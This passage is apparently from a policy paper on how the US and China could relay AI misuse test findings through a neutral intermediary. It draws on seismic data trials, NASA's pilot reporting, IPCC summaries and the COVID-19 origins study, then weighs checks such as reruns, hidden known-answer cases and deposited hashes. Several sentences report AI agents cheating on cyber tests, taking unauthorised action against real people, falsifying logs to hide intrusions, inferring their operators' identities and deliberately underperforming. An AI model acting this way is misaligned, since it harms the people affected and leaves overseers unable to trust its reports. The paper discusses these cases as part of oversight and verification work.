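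The agreed formats worked well, with errors in fewer than 2% of about 36,000 messages, but stations reported about a fifth of their 65,000 signals after the deadline. The final bulletins, due within seven days, were generally a day or two late, and a few were at least 15 days late.

The four centres also disagreed more than the experts had hoped. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, and about 60% appeared in the reports of at least three. If the centres had missed events at random, the 40% figure would mean that each caught about 80% of events, and at least three centres would have reported about 81% of them, rather than 60%. The centres may have used different procedures, or some signals may have been too faint for more than one or two centres to detect.

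The full traces helped, particularly in estimating an event's depth, which matters because nobody can set off a bomb tens of kilometres underground. When centres asked for extra waveforms, they found several hundred unreported signals. Some centres answered these requests in time, but others lacked the software or staff.

Two losses were more serious. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the bulletins recorded small quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America thinly. The experts had also not yet tried to determine whether a given event was an earthquake or an explosion, the question that mattered most to governments. They reported where and when the ground had shaken and left governments to draw their own conclusions, which probably made it easier for rivals to take part.

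A third trial began on 1 January 1995, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, according to the National Research Council. It used a single international centre, about 50 primary stations and 100–150 auxiliary ones. NORSAR (1996), the Norwegian seismic institute, concluded after a year that the design worked, although Norway had helped to run the trials and was partly judging its own work. North and Stead report that the trial had collected data from more than 200 facilities by the time the treaty's organisation in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. The group had needed nearly 24 years to reach this point. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force 25 years later, but the data exchange went ahead anyway.

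### Pilots' reports to NASA

Pilots and air traffic controllers see many near misses, but they have little reason to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed a fatal TWA crash two months later, and the warning stayed inside the company. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports for six months, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that such a scheme would work only if someone else received the reports, and suggested NASA.

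NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to December 2023, including 106,087 received that year. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days. They see the full report, including the reporter's name, and may phone the reporter to clarify a confusing passage. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, remove the remaining identifying details and destroy the original.

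NASA publishes a stripped record in a public database or, for urgent hazards, sends an alert to whoever can fix the problem. It cannot order anyone to act, but when it passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

The reporter has two protections. The FAA may not ask who was involved in an incident, and NASA may not reveal it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years.

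The system loses much of its information by design. NASA destroys the originals, so nobody can return to them with a new question. It has sent about one alert for every 278 reports. Staffing has also limited the system. Some years ago, InvestigateWest reported that analysts fully processed only 20% of reports, and the system's director said at the time that its funding had been flat since 1997.

The reports are also a poor guide to how often anything happens. An unsigned reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistakenly treat the database as a valid statistical sample. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The promise of immunity may also affect who writes in. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so many of the others probably come from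 people with something to gain by filing. Their accounts may still be true, but counts of violations are hard to interpret as a result.

NASA isn't neutral in the way Sweden was, because it belongs to the same government as the FAA, which helps pay for the system. Pilots trust it because it has no power to punish them and cannot identify them to the FAA, which does have that power.

### Climate summaries that governments approve

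The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research, so it has no secrets to protect. At the end of the process, governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, but they only "accept" the long report, without negotiating its wording (IPCC, 2024). Authors may then change the long report where necessary to make it consistent with the summary.

The best-known example of what approval can remove comes from the Berlin session of 7–12 April 2014, on ways to cut emissions. The draft sorted countries into four income groups to show where emissions were growing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that delegates from 107 countries could not agree on those groups and deleted four figures. One showed carbon dioxide emissions by region, two showed greenhouse gases by income group, and the last compared the emissions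 each group produced with the emissions from making the goods it consumed.

Delegates also deleted two paragraphs and part of a third. One country proposed that the summary at least refer readers to the chapters containing the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others opposed this too, and the references were removed. Germany then tried unsuccessfully to restore a sentence saying that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

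Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, set out the objectors' statistical argument that countries move between income groups over time, which can distort comparisons. Suppose two rich countries emit 10 tonnes per person, and two middle-income countries of the same size emit 6 and 2. If the 6-tonne country moves into the rich group, the average falls from 10 to 8.7 in the rich group and from 4 to 2 in the middle-income group, although nobody's emissions have changed. Keeping each country in a fixed group also creates distortions.

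That is a good reason to add a footnote, but a poor one for removing a reference to a chapter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin put more weight on politics. The objecting governments feared that a focus on income would draw attention away from the rich world's past emissions and put the burden on their own countries. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the material stayed in the full report. But far fewer officials read a 16-chapter volume than its summary.

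Berlin was not typical. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found that every summary they measured grew during approval, as reported in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. The growth ranged from 17% to 53%, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Passages on observed warming grew by 67%, while the 2014 section on international cooperation shrank by 66%. In one summary that the researchers followed through every stage, most of the changes came before the final session. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so they weren't complete outsiders.

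A 2023 IPCC draft stated that solar and wind power were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. After Saudi Arabia objected, the approved version said only that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching, according to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*. The new sentence is two words longer but makes a much weaker claim. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* describes how fossil-fuel producers also had references to the need to phase out fossil fuels removed from the same round of reports.

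Governments can also influence the text before the final session. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) found that governments' written comments on a draft followed their national interests. A companion study of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), found that authors were more likely to accept a government's comment if they worked in that country. Authors employed directly by governments didn't show this favouritism, so Crippa and Bayer attribute it to career incentives rather than orders. An academic may want a government appointment, or public money for the field that the report highlights.

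That finding is a correlation, and authors may understand their own government's comments better. In an experiment within a survey of IPCC authors, a comment's nationality made no difference to whether they accepted it. Crippa and Bayer think this is because each respondent decided alone and could not justify the choice by citing a longer report. If they are right, bias is more likely where authors share responsibility and can give a respectable reason for their choices.

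Approval has a benefit that the other three cases lack, because governments rarely challenge a summary they have approved. *Governmental Approval* describes the summary's "perceived binding force" in climate negotiations. But besides removing text, approval takes time. The 2014 summary came seven years after its predecessor, and in April 2026 Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reported that governments were still deadlocked over when the next set of reports should appear.

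### The joint study of COVID-19's origins

In 2020, WHO's member states asked WHO to study where the COVID-19 virus had come from. China held the patient records, market samples and laboratory files, and WHO had no power to demand them. Under terms WHO had agreed with Beijing, Chinese scientists carried out the first studies. A joint team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts then reviewed the results in Wuhan in January and February 2021.

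The international members asked for the individual records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, told Reuters afterwards that they had received only a summary. The records could have shown when each patient fell ill and what each had said about visiting markets. With only totals, the international members could not check how others had sorted the cases.

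Both halves of the team had to agree on the report, which appeared at the end of March. It called transmission through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

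The report lost much of its authority on the day it came out. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, said in a joint statement that the study had been significantly delayed and had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. China disagreed, and its health commission was still citing the 2021 study as the standard in June 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

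In July 2021 WHO created a permanent advisory group of 27 independent experts, whose report did not need China's approval. After more than three years and 52 meetings, the group concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) added that China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Global News reported that the group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said it could not evaluate the possibility of a laboratory accident without that data.

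Some Chinese data emerged outside these requests. In March 2023 the advisory group commented on genetic data that China's disease control centre had newly released, about three years after Chinese scientists took the samples at the Huanan market in early 2020. In WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the group urged researchers to publish any remaining data.

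Governments other than China also held information back. The advisory group asked China, Germany and the United States about an unpublished intelligence report that had appeared in the press, and had received nothing when it wrote its own report, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive*. The United States had signed the 2021 statement complaining about incomplete data.

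China's health commission said the 2025 report contained false information based on speculation, and blamed manipulation by certain countries. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members defended their work in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, and wrote that certainty would have to wait for more data. Replacing the joint team with an independent one solved the problem of negotiated wording but did not improve access.

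### Conditions that helped

The table compares the cases on four conditions. "Not needed" means that the problem did not arise.

| Condition | Seismic trials | Pilots' reports | Climate summaries | COVID-19 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed format | Yes | Yes | Partly: a shared scale for certainty | No |
| Data collected in order to share it | Yes | Yes | Not needed: already public | No |
| No government veto over wording | Yes, for the bulletins | Yes | No | Not in 2021; yes for the later group |
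| Protection for the sender | Little needed | Yes | Not needed | No |

Each of these conditions has a plausible mechanism for causing success, though four cases are too few to prove that it does. Some of the conditions would apply to misuse findings better than others.

**Agreed formats.** The seismologists ran short tests of their forms and communication links before the full trial, which is probably why so few messages contained format errors. Two testers could try out a relay in the same way by sending a harmless, old public result, such as AISI's early test of Mythos, through the whole process. They would learn how long each approval took and which details the editing removed. A mistake would do no harm, because anyone could compare the message that arrived with the original.

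The seismic analogy fails because uplift scores have no common scale. A seismogram measures ground movement, which is the same physical quantity whoever records it. Two testers could fill in the same form correctly and still produce uplift scores that shouldn't be compared. Even with a common physical quantity, the four seismic centres all agreed on only 40% of events. AI models also change within months, so governments can't take the ten years that separated the first seismic trial from the third.

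**Data collected in order to share it.** Countries joined the seismic trials knowing that the others would see their records, and pilots fill in NASA's form to report to NASA. The Wuhan patient records, by contrast, were kept for treatment and outbreak control. By the time WHO asked for them, they had become possible evidence about who was responsible for a pandemic.

Most misuse findings resemble the patient records, because laboratories and agencies produce them to decide on a release or to inform their own government. A relay would work better with tests whose owners had agreed, before seeing the results, to share them. Otherwise, a laboratory that ran ten tests and got three alarming results could send only the other seven, and the recipient would not know about the three.

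A laboratory could evade this by testing its models privately first and volunteering only those that did well. An outsider could limit that by choosing the models, at least among those anyone can download. The condition would work poorly for the most urgent findings, such as an unexpected danger in a model just before release, because nobody will have promised in advance to share them.

The Berlin deletions and the 2021 report's treatment of the laboratory hypothesis show what a government can do to a text that needs its consent. Banning every veto over wording would be too broad a rule for misuse findings, because the owner must keep control of its own secrets. NASA's practice offers a narrower rule. NASA always removes the reporter's identity, but the FAA cannot soften a warning because it is embarrassing. In a relay, CAISI could approve what a message reveals about its methods, while the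 government whose model the message concerned would have no say over the conclusion. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this, since its chair decides the wording.

The rule fails when the owner of a finding is also its subject. China held the COVID-19 data and was also the country under suspicion. An American laboratory with an alarming result about its own unreleased model would be in the same position, and no rule about wording can make an owner hand over data. Open models avoid the problem because anyone can test them.

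Giving up the veto also weakens governments' commitment to the findings, since Beijing is less likely to dispute a sentence that its own officials approved. The IPCC's two layers suggest a compromise, with a results sheet that no government can edit and a short joint statement that both governments approve. The sheet should stay fixed even if the statement contradicts it, whereas IPCC rules can require authors to change the long report to match the summary.

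**Protection for the sender.** Of the four cases, the FAA's failed scheme gives the clearest evidence that protecting senders matters. It received no reports in six months. After the recipient changed and senders were promised immunity, reports rose to about 400 a month in the programme's early days. Both changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Each government could copy the immunity at home without the other's agreement. Washington could promise not to punish a laboratory for a good-faith finding that it had cleared for a relay, which would reduce the fear of another sudden export letter. Beijing could assure the Shanghai researchers in writing that sharing a cleared result would not count as espionage.

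Anonymity will work less well for AI findings. A pilot's report is one of more than 100,000 a year, but the source of a serious biological test is often easy to guess. No one can offer immunity between states. If China admitted that one of its models was dangerous, no neutral body could stop the United States from using the admission to justify new restrictions.

### Blame

The amount of blame at stake may explain the outcomes just as well as any of these conditions, since the two cases that worked best were the ones in which the information was least likely to be used against whoever supplied it. The seismic trials began before any treaty banned all nuclear tests, so an underground explosion in the records was not in itself a violation. NASA's rules withhold immunity for accidents and crimes. In Berlin the dispute was about who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, and in Wuhan it was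 about responsibility for a pandemic.

If so, it matters a great deal whether a misuse finding is shared before or after an attack. A warning that an open model could help a novice make a pathogen is uncomfortable for the model's developer, but it does not accuse anyone of an attack. After an attack in which the model was used, the same test result would become evidence of negligence, and the developer's government would have much the same reasons to withhold it that China had in 2021.

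## Keeping relayed findings credible and timely

A government that fears blame for a misuse finding has a reason to soften it, and the government receiving the finding knows that. If CAISI's pathogen result reached Beijing through a neutral institute, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it and whether it still described the best models, since the relay might have taken months.

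### Reasons for doubt

A sender may exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, and even the best mediator can only partly correct this bias. It may also withhold the results of tests on its own models, or send only what it has already published, which looks cooperative but gives the receiver no new information.

Reporting that its own model is dangerous should not earn a source the extra trust people often give to embarrassing admissions, because a high cyber score is also a boast. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick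 presented the assessment as proof that America leads in AI. An official in Beijing could cite the same results as proof that American models are more dangerous.

A result can also be wrong without anyone lying. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its index of publications. A model that finds the answer without carrying out the attack will score too high. A fault in the test can also make scores too low. In the safety institutes' 2025 joint test of AI agents, both models failed one task in all ten attempts because, UK AISI found, the test machine couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser.

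### Repeating the test

The intermediary can check a finding most directly by running the test again. If it gets a similar score, the receiver has good evidence that the sender didn't invent the result. Reading the sender's transcripts takes less effort, but a determined sender could forge them.

The British and American testers tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step simulated network that AISI had used for Mythos, and the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so Singapore's institute could run the model itself, but to repeat the test it would also need AISI's network or a similar one.

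If the true success rate is 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the institute might wrongly conclude that the first testers had exaggerated. The institute would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI allowed Mythos up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and at that limit 29 attempts could use 2.9 billion tokens.

Cyber tests can also cause harm themselves. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its security arrangements, but a less experienced institute would face the same risk.

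The Kimi K3 test was a joint effort by two allies, so it is a close but inexact precedent for a neutral body checking another party's claim. Rerunning a test also can't reveal findings that the sender chose not to submit.

### Starting with a model both sides can download

Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model. Before exchanging findings about other models, both sides could test the same downloadable model, so that any gap between their scores comes from method or chance. AISI has already tested the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and either would be a sensible choice if paired with an American open model.

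In the hacking part of the 2025 joint test, in which neither the United States nor China took part, the testers agreed on a common baseline for attempts, tokens, tools and temperature, and each institute then varied the settings. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the more sensitive model's average score on the easier exercises by about 39%, according to UK AISI, while the other model's score changed much less.

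That difference limits what a baseline can do. Suppose American testers score the shared model at 40% and Chinese testers score it at 20%, and China then reports 30% for one of its closed models. Doubling that figure could be a mistake, because the closed model might need no correction if the gap came from a difference in temperature settings. The two sides would do better to find the cause of the gap and agree on one method.

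This check is easy to run, since it needs no secret files and no access to anyone's unreleased model. It proves little about honesty, because a tester could be careful with the shared model but not with its own. A government might also hold back its best elicitation methods on the shared model to avoid revealing its abilities to the other side.

### Mixing in results with a known answer

An intermediary can test a laboratory by secretly including cases whose answers it already knows. It might send ten models to examine without saying that it has altered three of them, for example by removing most of their knowledge of pathogens. A laboratory that reports those three as dangerous is either careless or inventing results. If a laboratory falsifies one result in five at random, the intermediary will catch it about 59% of the time with four hidden cases and about 89% of the time with ten.

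Those figures hold only if the laboratory can't recognise the hidden cases. It could compare an altered model with the original download, so the intermediary would have to disguise its changes, which accounts for most of the cost. Removing knowledge from a model is much safer than adding it, since nobody should train a model to be better at biological weapons just to check a laboratory. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Two versions of a model, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would make a good pair of hidden cases.

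AISI has used a similar idea to judge detection methods. In December 2025 it published the results of an auditing game, in which one team hides a trait in some models and another tries to find it. The game compared ten ways of catching models that underperform on purpose. Nobody appears to have tried the check in a relay.

### Depositing a fingerprint of the full record

When a sender gives the intermediary a summary, it can keep the full test record at home and deposit only the record's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string of characters computed from the file. With a modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. If a dispute arises, the sender shows the record to an agreed inspector, who computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the one deposited.

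The sender has to add a long random number to the record before computing its fingerprint. Without it, a file containing only the number of successes in ten attempts would have just eleven possible contents, and the receiver could compute all eleven fingerprints and see which one matched.

The sender could also fingerprint each transcript separately, so the inspector could open a few at random. If the summary misdescribed two of ten attempts, an inspector who opened three transcripts would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one of the two.

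A matching fingerprint proves that the sender hasn't changed the record since depositing it, but the record may have been false from the start. Even an honest company could unknowingly deposit a false log if an AI agent had tampered with it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

A fingerprint also can't reveal a test that the sender never deposited. The sender could address this by depositing a numbered fingerprint of each test plan before running the test. If the intermediary holds fingerprints of ten plans and receives seven results, the receiver knows three are missing. The sender could still refuse to hand over the missing results or show a record, much as China withheld patient records from the COVID-19 study.

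Computing a fingerprint takes very little computing power, and software developers routinely use fingerprints to check downloads. It isn't clear how many AI testers use them for test records. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work on verifiable audits, a more ambitious approach that lets outsiders confirm the reported results. Such an audit would also have to show that the record came from the model named in the summary, which a fingerprint alone can't do.

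| Check | Catches exaggeration? | Reveals hidden results? | Catches honest mistakes? | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Yes | No | Usually | Nearly, by allied institutes |
| Shared open model | No | No | Differences in method | Yes, without the US or China |
| Known answers | Often | No | Yes | Yes, on detection methods |
| Fingerprint | Only if the sender opens the record | Only if it deposits its plans first | No | Unknown |

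### What delay costs

Even a true finding loses value while it waits. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by how long a human expert would need, and it requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. If a result is *t* months old, the best current models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

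2^(t/4.7)

The length of tasks that models can manage grows about 2.4-fold in six months and 5.9-fold in twelve. If a finding that models could manage one-hour tasks took a year to arrive, models would by then manage tasks of nearly six hours.

AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time may already be too long. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months, which would mean a 2.8-fold increase in a year. The February estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model is left out, or a 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold yearly increase. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster one. Both models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test suite can no longer measure them well.

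This calculation applies to findings about the best models in general. A finding about one open model goes out of date more slowly because the model file doesn't change, though better tools may increase what the model can do. AISI's figure covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how fast a biological finding goes out of date.

| Route | Age of the result | Factor | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
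| International AI Safety Report | 2 to 14 months on arrival | 1.3 to 7.9 | Published results |
| Joint tests by safety institutes | 16 months by November 2026 | 10.6 | Methods and anonymous scores |
| Incident line | Hours or days, if it works | About 1 | Incidents |

The three published joint tests date from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none since. Joint work can be faster. The British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment about a week after the model's release, a delay that adds only about 3%.

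Aggregating findings takes longer because the intermediary has to wait until it has enough of them. UK AISI began running tests in November 2023 and published its first analysis of trends across them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

A warning about a closed model needs to arrive before an open model can do the same things. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap was 6 to 10 months. If testers obtained their findings as each closed model came out and passed them on in a yearly report, with delays spread evenly between 2 and 14 months, then at a gap of 4 to 7 months only a sixth to two fifths of the warnings would arrive in time.

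The incident line would be much faster, but a warning sent within the first hour can be harder to believe because nobody would have had time to check it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

Public statements don't specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would therefore need to know which line to use for a major AI-driven cyber attack.

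### Signs that a relay is failing

A leak would probably end a relay faster than anything else. Triolo told VOA that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how the sensitive information is protected, and a relay would carry more sensitive information than that channel does. A leak would be obvious if a phrase from a relayed summary appeared in a newspaper. It would be harder to notice if a foreign laboratory adopted an elicitation method it could only have learned from the relay.

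Transcripts can leak sensitive details even when no official is careless. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Anyone editing transcripts for a relay would have to look for such details as well as dangerous ones.

The intermediary can easily count the items each side sends, but it should wait until it has enough of them before concluding that the traffic is one-way. If each side were equally likely to send each item, a split of five to one or worse among six items would happen about 22% of the time. The count should also leave out anything the receiver could already have read, because a side could otherwise balance the numbers by sending press releases.

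A country that sends findings only about the other side's models appears to be withholding findings about its own. CAISI has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and in late 2024 its predecessor published joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment came out the month after officials reportedly told it to pause its public evaluation reports. Either the pause had ended or it didn't cover this report, but readers in Beijing might suspect that it applied only to American models.

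Lutnick's comment on Kimi K3 concerned a public report, so it broke no confidence. If an official used a relayed finding in the same way, whoever sent it would probably stop sending findings. The intermediary could ask both governments to promise not to quote relayed findings in trade disputes, though it couldn't enforce the promise. The intermediary should also be wary if a government disputes a definition only after a result has gone against that government.

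Withdrawal would most likely follow a dispute over something else. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and the trade truce has a January deadline, according to The Straits Times. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reports.

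A government can withdraw without announcing it, by postponing meetings or taking longer to approve each text. The intermediary could make silence easier to interpret by asking each side for a message every month, even if it is only "nothing to report".

### A scorecard for relays

A relay's users could judge it on four measures. The receiver would record the share of items that were new to it, and the intermediary would record the time from the end of each test to the arrival of the result. The third measure is the share of results that the receiver, or someone it trusts, could reproduce. The fourth is the number of decisions the receiver made differently because of the results, such as delaying a model's release or repairing hospital systems sooner.

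Improving one measure can worsen another. A full rerun makes a result more believable but delays it, so an intermediary judged only on speed would skip it.

| Measure | Singapore's institute | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the receiver | Unknown: no known relay | Almost nothing, for a specialist | Almost nothing so far, for a specialist |
| Delay | Unknown for a relay; last joint test published July 2025 | 2 to 14 months | About 1 to 13 months, if it keeps its 2026 pace |
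| Reproducible | Partly: public exercises, but unnamed models | Depends on the original source | Depends on the source; the biology passage cites none |
| Decisions changed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row would look better for an official who doesn't read technical reports, since a published finding may still be new to them. Outsiders can't fill in the last row, and the governments may not be able to either, because officials rarely record which document changed their minds. The receiver could briefly report back whether each item was new and whether anyone had acted on it. If that revealed too much, the receiver could report only yearly totals.
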